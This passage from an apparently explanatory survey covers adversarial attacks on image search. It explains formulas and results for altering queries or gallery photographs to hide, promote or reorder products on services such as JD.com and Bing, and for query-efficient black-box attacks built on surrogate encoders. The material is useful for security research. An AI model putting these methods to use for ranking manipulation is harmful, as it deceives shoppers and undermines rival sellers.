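Here yᵢ is the rating of the item at rank i. The numerator increases with the item's rating, and the denominator reduces the item's contribution further down the list. Dividing by the highest possible score gives the normalised version, NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1. For the attack, the ideal order is the reverse of the correct one, so in the three-candidate example C is rated 2, B 1 and A 0. The original order A, B, C scores 2.13 out of a possible 3.63, an NDCG of 0.59.

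Ranks change in jumps, so this score has no useful gradient. Li and colleagues therefore take the candidates in pairs and calculate how much the score would change if the two in each pair swapped places. The distances do change smoothly, so the method uses their gradient, weighting each pair by that change in score and a factor based on the two distances. Swapping A and C would raise the NDCG by 0.41, compared with 0.10 for A and B and 0.07 for B and C, so the method works mostly on moving C ahead of A. To keep the number of pairs manageable, it samples candidates from clusters of similar pictures instead of using a full gallery.

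The pattern also has to fit pictures of any size, so at each training step Li and colleagues resize the photograph at random to between 256 and 1,024 pixels and stretch the pattern to match. On one AlexNet-based encoder, a pattern trained at a fixed 362 pixels reduced the search system's score by 17 per cent on average. Training with random resizing increased the reduction to 57 per cent.

The pattern cut the strongest encoder's mAP from 86.2 to 31.7 on Oxford5k and from 90.7 to 32.1 on Paris6k, two older sets of about 5,000 and 6,400 pictures with landmark queries. Taking the whole list into account helped only a little. A simpler version, which used a triplet loss to move distant pictures ahead of near ones, caused an average drop only one to four percentage points smaller for each of the six encoders.

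The pattern carried over well between encoders that shared a network design and differed only in pooling. The average loss was only 8 to 24 per cent between different designs. An attacker who knows the design of a service's network can narrow that gap by training a surrogate on the rankings the service returns.

Li and colleagues also tried the pattern on Google Images in 2018 or 2019. They submitted 100 landmark photographs with and without it, and 62.85 per cent of the pictures returned for the clean versions were missing from the results for the altered ones. The results changed, but they may not have become wrong, because replacing one photograph of a building with another of the same building would also count as a missing result. A comparison with ordinary noise or compression would have helped show how much of the change was due to the attack. Google has since changed its visual search.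 *QAIR* (2021), a study of attacks on Microsoft's Bing Visual Search, warned that frequent updates to the engine could make an altered picture useless within days.

### Generators that alter any query

A generator is a neural network that learns to produce perturbations. It takes longer to prepare than a universal pattern, but it can fit a perturbation to each new picture in a single pass instead of many small steps. *Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks on Deep Feature-based Retrieval with GAN* (2019) used a generator to make queries return irrelevant results, and reported that the altered queries also worked on other models.

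A later design, ATA-GAN, tries to make the search return results the attacker has chosen. Its generator receives the original picture and a target picture, and its feature integration module selects features from both to build the perturbation. During training, a discriminator network judges the generator's output, as is usual in a generative adversarial network. Because the target is an input, an attacker can change it without retraining the generator. According to *GAN-Based Adversarial Attacks on Image Retrieval*, an undated summary from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, the ranked lists for altered pictures were more than 91.2 per cent similar to those for their targets on the Oxford5k and Paris6k datasets.

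That figure comes from the group that built the system. The summary doesn't give a perturbation budget or any results on an encoder the generator wasn't trained against, which is the case where Tolias and colleagues' attack failed. For now, ATA-GAN is better evidence that targeted attacks can be fast than that they work on an unknown service.

### Protecting a picture from image search

The owner of a picture may be the one who wants a search to fail. Liu, Zhao and Larson (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Queries?*, give the example of criminals who search shared photographs for people who own valuable things and are away on holiday. Their method, Perturbations for Image Retrieval Error (PIRE), alters the owner's picture before anyone else gets it. It looks for the perturbation v that solves

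maximise ‖f(x) − f(x + v)‖², subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε

The calculation begins with a random perturbation because at the unaltered picture the distance is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction to follow. Face cloaks apply a similar idea to portraits.

After 500 rounds, PIRE cut mAP from 78.4 to 3.9 on Oxford5k and from 87.3 to 10.5 on Paris6k. These queries showed only the main building. With whole pictures, mAP on Oxford5k fell from 74.4 to 2.3. When Liu and colleagues instead added random noise that degraded the pictures about as much, mAP fell only to 71.5. This is convincing evidence that PIRE's effect comes from the calculated direction of the change rather than from loss of quality alone.

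The protection has several weaknesses:

- **Visible changes.** On a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical, the altered Oxford5k queries scored 0.74 after 500 rounds. With 200 rounds they scored 0.80, but mAP recovered to 23.0.
- **Resizing and cropping.** Shrinking the altered query to 80 per cent of its size brought mAP back to 41.4, and halving it brought mAP to 55.9, close to the 65.1 that a clean query reached at that size. Cropping to 90 per cent restored only 24.1. A snooper could shrink every picture before searching, and a website that shrinks uploads would do it for him.
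- **Older search methods.** A system that matched local details with hand-designed features, without a neural network, dropped only from 52.6 to 40.9 on Oxford5k.

Ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so rounding can erase very small changes when the user saves the picture. PIRE originally multiplied its perturbation by ten to prevent this, which left obvious marks. The improved version, which produced the Oxford5k and Paris6k results above, enlarges the changes only as much as necessary.

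PIRE carried over to another network. Perturbations computed on a VGG-based encoder cut the mAP of the ResNet-based system from 74.4 to 2.9. However, the altered pictures were noticeably worse, with structural similarity about 0.15 lower. Liu and colleagues also reported that the results on Google Images changed in unexpectedly many cases, but they gave no count.

Wide use of such alterations would create another problem, because altered pictures would enter the gallery. Liu and colleagues tested this with one query from each data set, replacing all of its correct gallery pictures with altered versions. For the Oxford query, average precision was 93.9 before any alteration and 2.8 when only the query was altered. It rose to 34.5 when the gallery pictures were altered in the same way. For the Paris query, the figures were 89.5, 7.4 and 48.9. Pictures that start close together probably move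 in similar directions, so some stay close.

Using 500 rounds for the query and 200 for the gallery lowered the figures to 22.4 and 36.4, which suggests that owners should vary their settings. Two queries are too few to show how much this helps in general. Searching with one copy of an altered file will still return other copies of the same file, so the owner needs a different perturbation for every upload. The owner can do nothing about clean copies already public.

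A copyright owner can also use the same calculation to make a picture easier to find. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes altering a picture before release so that its embedding moves closer to the approximation stored by an index with product quantisation. The index then loses less information about the picture, so a later search with an edited copy is more likely to find the original.

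### What newer encoders change

The drops measured by Zheng, Tolias, Li, Liu and their colleagues all come from convolutional networks. Recent encoders such as SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 use a different design, the transformer, and learn from far more pictures. They also cope better with ordinary damage. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the best result among the encoders it compares on ImageNet-C, a test with corruptions such as noise and blur. This is weak evidence of resistance to an attack, because these corruptions are not designed to fool the encoder.

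Researchers have attacked transformers, though mostly older ones. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes an attack on the attention mechanism, which relates different areas of a picture to each other, and includes a universal version with a budget of 12/255. The reported success rates of 99.43 and 98.87 per cent on two sets of captioned photographs appear to be for text searches over altered pictures, which would mean that the gallery was changed, not the query. When the altered picture was the query and captions were the candidates, the attack also did better than rival methods that changed both picture and text.

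*Dithering Defense* (2026) measures how landmark search using a small version of DINOv2, DINOv3's predecessor, performs under attack. Place recognition, which finds where a photograph was taken by searching for similar views, had also moved to DINOv2. But according to *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026), researchers in that field had tested those models against changes of season and daylight rather than deliberate perturbations.

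The attack in *From Clouds to Hallucinations* (2026) adds plausible weather effects to aerial or satellite pictures, rather than a faint pixel pattern, so that a search with a CLIP-style encoder returns texts about weather instead of the scene. A language model then writes its answer from those texts, so the answer can be wrong too. Limiting the pixel changes matters little for this attack, because a viewer may notice the haze and still have no reason to suspect it.

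Measurements of query attacks on encoders released in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, and the older percentages can't be used to estimate the damage to SigLIP 2 or DINOv3. White-box attacks will probably still work on both, because their parameters are public and an attacker can compute gradients even if a model is robust to noise. Gemini Embedding 2 is harder to attack because Google keeps its parameters private.

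## Raising, lowering and reordering chosen items

A seller who attacks an image search wants his own product in the results, a rival's product out of them, or the two in a different order. A search that returns random pictures is of little use to him. The attack succeeds only if the chosen item ranks where he wants it among its competitors, so the contents of the gallery now matter.

Zhou and colleagues designed two attacks that raise or lower chosen images in the search results. The candidate attack alters one gallery image to change its rank for a chosen set of queries. The query attack alters one query to change the ranks of a chosen set of gallery images.

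### From a wanted order to a loss

Ideally, someone promoting a candidate c would look for the perturbation r that gives it the lowest total rank over his set of queries Q:

minimise Σ_q Rank(q, c + r), subject to ‖r‖∞ ≤ ε

The rank has no gradient that PGD can use, so the attack uses a loss built from pairwise comparisons. Item c ranks first for query q exactly when it is nearer to q than every competing item x is, that is, when d(q, c) < d(q, x) for every x. Each inequality becomes a term [d(q, c) − d(q, x)]₊, which is zero if the inequality holds and otherwise equals how much farther c is from q than x is. The loss is the sum of these terms over all competitors and all queries in the set.

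In the three-candidate example, C starts at 60° from the query, behind A at 10° and B at 25°.

| C's angle | C's distance | Items ahead of C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1.000 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 40° | 0.684 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 20° | 0.347 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Just under 10° | 0.174 | 0 | 0 |

The term for B disappears when C passes 25°, and the term for A disappears when C comes within 10° of the query.

The loss is closely related to the rank it replaces. While two items are ahead of C, the loss falls by two for every unit that C's distance shrinks. With one item ahead, it falls by one. PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so for a single query this number makes no difference, and the attack simply pulls C towards the query. The competitors only determine when it can stop. With several queries, the number does matter:

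∇L = Σ_q n_q ∇d(q, c)

Here n_q is the number of items still ranked ahead of the candidate for query q, so the queries for which the candidate ranks worst have the most influence.

To lower an item, the attacker reverses the subtraction in each term, giving [d(q, x) − d(q, c)]₊. For A in the example, the loss starts at 1.08 and reaches zero once A lies beyond C, at more than 60°.

The query attack uses the same terms, but moving the query changes both distances in each term. The gradient pulls the query towards C and pushes it away from every item still ahead of C, so the attacker needs to know where those items are even to promote a single product. C comes first once the query has turned 42.5°, which puts it halfway between B and C.

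### One candidate and one query

Zhou and colleagues give an item's rank as a percentage of the gallery, where 0 is the top and 100 the bottom. To test promotion, they paired randomly chosen queries and candidates, so the candidates started at 50 per cent on average. To test demotion, they chose pairs that were close together, so the candidates started within about the top 2 per cent. The attacks were white-box and ran for 32 rounds of PGD.

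The next table gives the average final rank with one query and one candidate, on encoders without the defences that the same authors propose.

| Data set | Budget (of 255) | Candidate attack: raise | Candidate attack: lower | Query attack: raise | Query attack: lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 77 | 3.3 | 69.9 | 3.7 | 83.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 77 | 1.0 | 95.0 | 0.5 | 94.2 |
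| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 8 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| CARS196 (cars) | 8 | 0.2 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 99.6 |
| Stanford Online Products | 8 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 99.1 |

Of these datasets, Stanford Online Products, a collection of eBay product photographs, most resembles a shop's catalogue. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the candidate attack raised an item from the middle of the ranking to the top 0.1 per cent, and lowered another from near the top to 99.3 per cent of the way down.

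The photographs were easier to attack than the digits, although the budget was only about a tenth as large. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is partly because a photograph has 150,528 pixel values and a digit has 784, so many more small changes can add up.

A rank of 0.1 per cent can still leave a picture well outside a shop's top ten results. In a gallery of 60,000 pictures, about half the size of the full eBay collection, it is 60th place. The figure is also an average. Most altered pictures may have ranked first while a few failures pulled the average down, or most may have ranked just below the visible results. A count of the pictures that reached the top ten would have shown which.

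Zhou and colleagues tested demotion by altering queries to push the first result out of the top four. On all five data sets, 0.0 per cent of first results stayed in the top four.

The choice of network made little difference. On the bird pictures, Zhou and colleagues attacked four convolutional networks, one of which they also trained with three other ways of selecting triplets. In every case the candidate attack raised items to 0.3 per cent or better and lowered them to 100.0 per cent. The minimum perturbation needed is less certain. In an earlier version of the work, *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (2020), Zhou, Niu and colleagues lowered product pictures to 99.7 per cent with a budget of about 2.5/255. The 2021 encoder used the same network design and training collection, but a budget of 2/255 lowered items only to 55.7 per cent. The small difference in budget is unlikely to explain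 the whole gap, so details of training probably matter too.

### Why several queries are harder

A seller wants his listing to appear for many shoppers, each searching with a different photograph, but a candidate is harder to raise for several queries at once. On MNIST, with the budget of 77/255, Zhou and colleagues raised a candidate to an average rank of 3.3 per cent for one query, 10.3 per cent for two, 14.1 per cent for five and 15.9 per cent for ten.

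The main reason is that a candidate cannot be close to two queries that are far from each other. If two queries lie at right angles, the best compromise is 45° from both. For w mutually perpendicular queries, the point equally close to all of them has a cosine of 1/√w with each. With ten queries, that is 0.316, or an angle of about 72°. Such a candidate may still be nearer to each query than most unrelated pictures are, but it will rank behind the query's real matches. MNIST has many such matches, because about a tenth of the gallery shows the same digit as the query. Zhou and colleagues also suspect that PGD has more trouble finding a good solution when it has to move the candidate toward many queries in different directions.

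Demotion hardly suffers from this problem. A candidate fell to 69.9 per cent for one query and 69.1 per cent for ten. The figures are close because all ten queries came from the candidate's own neighbourhood, so moving away from one meant moving away from the rest.

The promotion tests drew their queries at random, which made the task harder than the one most sellers would face. Someone selling running shoes wants to appear when people search with photographs of running shoes. The embeddings of those photographs probably lie close together, so one altered picture could appear in the results for many of them. Hubs are the other extreme, single pictures that appear in the results for thousands of unrelated queries.

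In another respect, the tests were easier than a seller's task. Zhou and colleagues measured each candidate's rank for the same queries they had used to compute the perturbation, whereas a seller has to prepare for photographs that nobody has taken yet. He could test his altered picture against photographs he had left out of the calculation, but the published percentages don't show how well it would do.

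### Keeping the other results plausible

The unrelated items that a plain query attack brings up, such as toasters in a search for a lamp, could give it away. The semantics-preserving query attack tries to prevent this. It picks the five most relevant results other than the chosen items and adds a second part to the loss, which rewards keeping those five near the top:

L = L_lower(chosen items) + ξ · L_raise(five companions)

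The weight ξ sets how much the attacker cares about the companions. Zhou and colleagues varied this weight in their 2020 tests on MNIST, attacking one item at a time.

| Weight ξ | Raising: chosen item | Raising: companions | Lowering: chosen item | Lowering: companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 33.6 | 94.1 | 89.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 55.5 | 35.6 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 0.6 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 37.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

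With ξ = 0, the plain attack lowered the chosen item to 94.1 per cent, but it also lowered the item's companions to 89.4 per cent. It therefore worked mostly by moving the query away from the whole neighbourhood, which ruined the search. Separating an item from its close neighbours is much harder.

In 2021, Zhou and colleagues replaced the fixed weight with one that grows exponentially as the companions slip:

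ξ = min(10⁹, exp(ζ · L_raise(five companions)))

For the product pictures, ζ is 70,000. A companion loss of 0.0001 gives a weight of about 1,100, and a loss of 0.0003 brings it to the ceiling of one billion. The attack can move the chosen items freely as long as the companions stay in place, but it has to restore the companions almost as soon as they move. The next table compares this attack with the plain query attack, again for one chosen item.

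| Data set and goal | Plain query attack | Semantics-preserving attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, raise from 50% | 3.7 | 29.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, raise from 50% | 0.5 | 40.3 |
| MNIST, lower from 0.5% | 83.8 | 2.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST, lower from 0.5% | 94.2 | 2.5 |
| CARS196, lower from 0.5% | 99.6 | 3.8 |
| Stanford Online Products, lower from 0.5% | 99.1 | 19.0 |

The semantics-preserving attack is far weaker in both directions, but the loss matters more for promotion. In Fashion-MNIST's test gallery of 10,000 pictures, an item raised to 40.3 per cent is in about 4,030th place, too low for shoppers to find. An item lowered to 2.5 per cent is in about 250th place, which is low enough to hide it. On the product pictures, 19.0 per cent of a 60,000-item gallery is about 11,400th place. An attacker could therefore hide a product while keeping the rest of the list believable, but could not promote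 an arbitrary product the same way.

A larger budget doesn't always help. On the car pictures, the semantics-preserving attack lowered an item to 10.0 per cent with a budget of 2/255 but only to 3.8 per cent with 8/255. Zhou and colleagues explain that a larger budget makes it easier to disturb the companions, which triggers a penalty so strong that the calculation goes into bringing them back instead of lowering the item.

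### Changing only the order

An attacker can also rearrange the products on a page without replacing any of them. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, imagine a website operator who claims to promote product A, the best seller, but has altered the site's photographs of it so that anyone who searches with one sees the rival products C and B first, and then A. All three belong in the results, so nothing looks wrong. Even a rise of one place can be valuable. In the mobile version of the Chinese shopping site Taobao, a page typically showed four results, the first an advertisement, so a product that rose from fourth to third place among the ordinary results would reach the first page.

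If the attacker wants k products in the order p₁, p₂, …, p_k, then each of them must be nearer to the query than all those after it. This gives k(k − 1)/2 inequalities, ten for five products and 300 for 25. The loss is

L = Σ_{i<j} [d(q, c_{pᵢ}) − d(q, c_{pⱼ})]₊ + ξ · L_raise(chosen items)

The first part puts the products in order, and the second keeps all of them near the top of the list.

As the three-candidate example showed, altering the query cannot produce every order. If B's embedding lies midway between those of A and C on a straight line, at a distance h from each, then for any query

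d(q, B)² = ½ d(q, A)² + ½ d(q, C)² − h²

so B is always nearer to the query than at least one of the others, and can never come last. No perturbation budget changes this. Zhou and colleagues therefore score the attack by how many pairs of products end up in the wanted order, not by whether the whole order is right.

The score is the number of pairs in the order the attacker wants minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. This is Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and averages 0 when the wanted order is random. Suppose the list is A, B, C, D, E and the attacker wants A, E, D, C, B. The four pairs that include A are in the right order and the other six are not, so the score is (4 − 6)/10 = −0.2.

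In a white-box test on the product pictures, leaving out the second part of the loss gave a correlation of 0.932 with the wanted order, but it pushed the five products from an average position of 3 down to about 975. With that part included and a budget of 4/255, their average position was about 6 and the correlation was 0.448, so 72 per cent of the pairs were in the wanted order. For 25 products at the same budget, the correlation was only 0.169.

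An outsider cannot compute this loss for a real service, because he has neither the encoder's gradient nor, usually, the distances. He sees only a ranked list that stops after the first N results. Zhou and colleagues adapted the correlation to this case as short-range ranking correlation, which also counts any pair with a missing product as −1. If E dropped out of the visible list and the other four products were in the wanted order, six pairs would be right and four would count as wrong, for a score of 0.2. The attacker can calculate this score from the visible results and adjust the query until it improves.

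### The test on JD.com

Zhou and colleagues tried this on SnapShop, JD.com's visual search service, through an interface that returned the 50 most similar products for an uploaded picture and allowed each user up to 500 searches a day. The interface also returned similarity scores, which they ignored to mimic services that hide them. They adjusted the picture using SPSA, a method that estimates a gradient from how the attack's score responds to random changes.

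The researchers first tested several perturbation budgets to find a suitable one. At 16/255, almost all of the five chosen products disappeared from the results, and at 4/255 only one to three usually remained. At 2/255 nearly all stayed but changed places, while at 1/255 the first result seldom moved and the others shifted slightly. An attacker who only wants to reorder products therefore has to use changes that shoppers are very unlikely to see.

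In one demonstration, with a photograph of traditional Chinese clothing and a budget of 1/255, the results changed from A, B, C, D, E to exactly A, E, D, C, B. This took 200 searches and about 170 seconds. The original scores for D and E were very close, at 0.5726 and 0.5700, so a small change was enough to swap them.

The larger test used random product photographs, a random target order each time, the same budget and at most 100 searches per attack.

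| Products to reorder | Attacks | Mean correlation | Pairs in the wanted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 204 | 0.390 | 69.5% |
| 10 | 200 | 0.187 | 59.4% |
| 25 | 153 | 0.039 | 52.0% |

Chance would put half the pairs in the wanted order. The attack clearly worked for five products, though results ranged from −0.6 to a perfect 1. It barely worked for 25 products. Tests on Microsoft's Bing Visual Search used a larger budget of 8/255 and showed a similar pattern, with a mean of 0.452 for five products and 0.001 for 25.

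In a larger laboratory simulation, with 1,000 searches allowed and a perturbation budget of 4/255, only 66 of 1,000 attacks on the product pictures put all five items in the intended order, compared with about eight expected by chance. The average correlation was 0.287. Trying random perturbations and keeping the best one reached 0.216, so much of the effect came from repeated attempts rather than from choosing the direction of the perturbation well.

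Zhou and colleagues also describe failures on JD.com. For a photograph of white shoes and one of a vase, the first result disappeared from the list. For a machine-learning textbook, the products ranked 22nd to 50th had identical scores, so the attack could not separate them.

### What a seller or website operator would need

A seller needs the encoder's gradient or a good surrogate to carry out the candidate attack. In the 2020 tests on MNIST, digits altered using a small network rose to 2.1 per cent of the way down that network's ranking, but only to 31.3 per cent on a ResNet-18. Demotion also transferred poorly by this measure, with digits falling to 93.9 per cent on the small network but only to 9.3 per cent on the ResNet-18. In a gallery of 10,000, however, 9.3 per cent is 930th place, so even a weak transfer can remove an item from view.

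A seller with a large catalogue might want one pattern to add to all his pictures instead of a separate calculation for each. Zhou and colleagues found such a pattern for MNIST, which raised digits to 18.1 per cent of the way down the ranking. It worked almost as well on new digits, raising them to 18.5 per cent, but this was still not near the top.

For the query attack, the attacker needs similar knowledge of the encoder, as well as the embeddings of competing products, which he could estimate by running public product photographs through his surrogate. He also has to get the altered picture to the shopper. An interceptor has too little time for 200 trial searches, but the operator of the promotional website can finish them beforehand.

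A surrogate is of little use for the order attack. When Zhou and colleagues moved altered clothing pictures from one encoder to another, the average correlation fell from 0.27–0.41 to almost exactly zero, even when the encoders were two copies of the same network trained from different random starting points. The attacker therefore has to tune each picture on the shop's own results, and a new listing or a change to the ranking can undo the work.

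### Resizing, compression and later ranking steps

Zhou and colleagues don't report how resizing or compression affects altered gallery pictures. The best evidence comes from altered queries, where Liu and colleagues found that shrinking the picture undid much of the damage. Shrinking weakens fine patterns most. If two neighbouring pixels change by +8 and −8, halving the picture averages them to zero, but if both change by +8, the change survives. Compression also tends to discard fine detail before coarse detail. A seller who ignored this could lose most of the effect when the shop processed his upload. If he knew the shop's usual sizes, he could include resizing in the calculation, as Tolias and colleagues did for queries. He could also download the published listing and check what remained of the perturbation.

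The order attack on JD.com had an advantage here because its feedback came from the service itself, after any resizing or compression, so perturbations that did not survive those steps did not improve the score. Bing's results barely changed under a budget of 1/255, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that Bing prepared pictures differently. Their method also searched over a coarse 32-by-32 grid instead of every pixel, which worked much better and probably made the changes harder to erase. But a shopper who takes a screenshot of the picture adds a step that the attacker did not tune for.

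Price and popularity affect attacks that raise an item differently from attacks that lower one. Suppose a shop adds 0.1 to the cosine similarity of a best seller and nothing to other items. In the three-candidate example, this raises A's score from 0.985 to 1.085. No change to C's picture can then put it ahead of A, because a cosine can't exceed 1. The bonus protects A much less from demotion. A falls behind C once its angle from the query passes about 66°, compared with 60° without the bonus.

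If a shop considers price and popularity only after it has collected a pool of similar items, as Mercari does with price, a ranking bonus for either cannot restore an item that an attacker has pushed out of the pool.

JD.com's scores may have depended on more than the similarity of one picture, because products with visually identical photographs received different scores, such as 0.5700 and 0.5521 in the same list. The order attack still worked, but Zhou and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from text, additional product photographs or something else. The test therefore provides little evidence about shops that give heavy weight to sales or price. If a shopper sorts the results by price, the attack does not change the order of the products that remain in the list.

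## Attacking a service through the results it returns

An attacker without access to the encoder sees only the images the search returns, usually without similarity scores or category labels. He can alter his query image slightly and search again, but most small alterations leave the results unchanged, so he can't tell whether he moved the embedding in a useful direction.

In the three-candidate example with the unrelated item D added at 90°, an attacker might want both original results, A and B, to disappear. The list is (A, B) until the query has turned 17.5°, then (B, A) until 35°, (B, C) until 42.5° and (C, B) until 57.5°. A and B are both gone only beyond 57.5°. If he checks only whether both are gone, he gets the same answer for the first 57.5°, so he has no reason to prefer one direction to another.

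*QAIR*, by researchers at Alibaba and three other institutions, presented what they called the first attack on image search designed for these conditions. The attack aims to push all of the original top k results out of the top k. Someone who has copied a protected design could use it against a rights check that searches a database with the copy and examines only the first results. Zhou and colleagues tested a simpler version of this goal when they pushed the first result out of the top four.

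### Turning two lists into a loss

Attacks on classifiers had already used ranks when scores were unavailable. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) describes the method for a service that returns its top k labels in order. The attacker scores a picture as k minus the rank of the desired label, then averages this score over many slightly altered copies of the picture, which gives a value that changes more gradually than the rank.

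An image search returns no labels, so *QAIR* compares the list before the attack with the list after it. Each rank i has a weight that shrinks quickly down the list:

wᵢ = (2^(k−i) − 1) / Σⱼ (2^(k−j) − 1)

For three results, the numerators are 3, 1 and 0, so the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. For each original result still in the list, the attacker multiplies the weight of its old rank by the weight of its new rank. The loss is the sum of these products. In the next table, the original results are A, B and C, in that order, and X and Y are new results.

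| New list | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 | 0.625 |
| A, X, Y | 0.75 × 0.75 | 0.5625 |
| X, A, Y | 0.75 × 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| C, B, A | 0.25 × 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| C, X, Y | 0 × 0.75 | 0 |

Pushing A from first to second place reduces the loss far more than removing both B and C. The last row shows a small flaw in the loss, which is zero even though C is still in the results, so the attacker has to check for leftover results separately.

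With 16 results, the first has half the total weight, the second a quarter and the tenth about a thousandth. A swap near the bottom therefore barely changes the loss, but any change is useful because the attack depends only on whether the loss rose or fell.

### Copying the encoder from its rankings

The attacker can use the loss to check whether a step helped, but not to choose which step to try. *QAIR* gets a direction for the step from a surrogate model, which it trains on the service's results.

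An attacker can train the surrogate on the order of the results. If similarity alone sets that order, the service's encoder placed the higher of any two results nearer to the query, so the query and the two results form a training triplet. A list of 1,000 results yields 499,500 triplets.

The attacker can collect these lists without owning any relevant pictures. He searches with an arbitrary image, picks ten results spread evenly through the first 1,000, and searches with each of those. Two more rounds bring the total to 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 searches. Spreading the picks keeps the pictures varied, since the top ten would look much alike. Li and colleagues had also trained a surrogate on rankings, first on samples from the whole list and then on the top results, but they started with a data set of pictures to rank.

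Few services show 1,000 results. The JD.com interface in the order attack returned 50, which gives 1,225 pairs, about a four-hundredth of the number from 1,000 results. Ten pictures chosen from the nearest 50 would also be much less varied than ten chosen from 1,000. If price or popularity affects the order, the surrogate will learn their effects as if they were visual similarity. *FRAME* (2025), a method for assessing the risks of attacks on machine learning, includes a hypothetical scenario in which a seller rebuilds a platform's ranking model in this way, using pictures from the catalogue, and then designs images that rank higher.

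### Correcting the surrogate with more searches

An attacker who relies on transfer alone can't recover if the surrogate's gradient points the wrong way for the real encoder. *QAIR* checks each step against the service:

1. Run several steps of a gradient attack on the surrogate to move the query away from a weighted average of its original results. This gives a direction.
2. Add a short trial step in that direction and search with the altered picture.
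3. Compare the loss with its previous value, move the picture in whichever direction lowers it, and clip the change to the perturbation budget.

If the loss hasn't changed, the attack doubles the next trial step to get past the range where the returned list stays the same. Each round counts as two searches, so a limit of 200 searches allows 100 rounds.

The laboratory tests used a convolutional encoder, a budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13/255) and at most 200 searches per picture. An attack succeeded if the old and new top 16 results had no images in common. The tests compared the attack with three decision-based methods, in which each search reveals only whether the attack has succeeded. These methods were allowed 10,000 searches. The next table gives the average number of searches in brackets, including those used in failed attacks.

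| Method | Birds (CUB-200) | Stanford Online Products | Clothes (In-Shop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAIR | 69.0% (93) | 90.4% (35) | 91.6% (35) |
| OptAttack | 4.0% (9,708) | 28.8% (7,931) | 94.8% (3,017) |
| Sign-Opt | 0.0% (8,833) | 37.2% (6,746) | 49.2% (5,564) |
| HopSkipJump | 0.0% (10,000) | 42.0% (5,888) | 47.2% (5,379) |

The decision-based methods had low success rates even though they replaced all 16 results in most cases. They start from a picture that already replaces the results, such as an unrelated photograph, and gradually make it look more like the original. After 10,000 searches, the picture usually still differed from the original by more than 0.05, so the attack counted as a failure. The exception was OptAttack on clothes, which slightly outperformed QAIR but used almost 90 times as many searches.

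If every failed QAIR attack used its full 200 searches, the successful ones took an average of about 45 on birds and 18 on products. These averages appear to leave out the 1,111 searches for the surrogate. Spread over the 250 product pictures in the test, those searches would add fewer than five per picture, but someone altering a single picture would need all 1,111.

### Which part does the work

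*QAIR* also tested simpler versions of the attack with the same limit of 200 searches. The versions in the first three rows of the next table use a loss that weights all results equally.

| Version | Birds | Products | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 1.0% | 48.0% | 31.0% |
| Directions from an ordinary ImageNet network | 32.0% | 81.2% | 78.4% |
| Directions from the extracted surrogate | 37.0% | 83.6% | 84.4% |
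| Extracted surrogate and weights by rank | 69.0% | 90.4% | 91.6% |

Most of the gain over random directions came from using a network trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Anyone can download such a network. Replacing it with a surrogate extracted from the target through 1,111 searches added only two to six percentage points. Weighting by rank helped much more on birds, where it nearly doubled the success rate.

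Raising the limit from 200 to 1,000 searches lifted success on birds only from 69 to 73 per cent, and on products from 90.4 to 92.0 per cent. The researchers suggest that the surrogate limits the gain because it isn't updated during the attack, so when its directions stop working, further searches along them achieve little. Random directions need many more searches but don't have this limitation.

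### When new results are still right

An attack can replace every original result and still leave the user with a good list. For example, a search for a sparrow may return 16 other sparrows in place of the first 16. The main limitation *QAIR* acknowledges is that its attack may therefore fail in practice when the gallery contains many relevant pictures.

The bird results suggest that this happened often. After the attack, 56 per cent of searches still returned a picture of the correct species in the top 16, although the attack counted as successful for 69 per cent. Because these figures add up to 125 per cent, at least a quarter of searches must have returned the right species even though the attack counted as successful. The bird collection has about 59 pictures per species, while the online products have about five per item. The search failed much more clearly on the products, where R@1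 fell from 72.4 to 1.6 per cent. Even there, 47.2 per cent of searches returned a correct item in the top 100, where a shopper who kept scrolling might find it.

The two measures can also differ in the opposite direction. Against one DenseNet-121 encoder, the attack replaced all 16 results for only 27 per cent of bird pictures, yet R@1 fell from 66 to 12 per cent. Under the stricter definition, the attack fails if a single original result remains near the bottom of the list, even if the top of the list is wrong.

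### The 2021 test on Bing

In 2021, *QAIR* reported a 98 per cent success rate against Bing Visual Search on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with an average of 33 searches per picture. This is strong evidence that an outsider could disturb a commercial service's results with very few searches, but the test conditions differed from those in the laboratory.

The budget was 0.1, or about 26/255, twice as large as before. The researchers also raised k to 100 because Bing's gallery could contain thousands of pictures similar to the query. They took their directions from an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, not from a surrogate extracted from Bing, so the result does not show whether an outsider could copy Microsoft's encoder. The test pictures came from the same collection as the network's training data, so the network may have worked better on them than it would on a seller's own photographs.

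The researchers show examples in which all the top results were new but still relevant, so the 98 per cent figure does not mean that the results were wrong that often. A comparison with ordinary compression would have helped here, as it would have in the earlier test on Google Images.

Nobody can now repeat the test in the same way, because it depended on an interface that let a program submit pictures and read the results. Microsoft's *Bing Visual Search* documentation lists that service among the Bing Search APIs, which the company's *bing search api retirement* notice scheduled for shutdown on 11 August 2025. The suggested replacement supplies web data to language models.

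### Newer tests on live services

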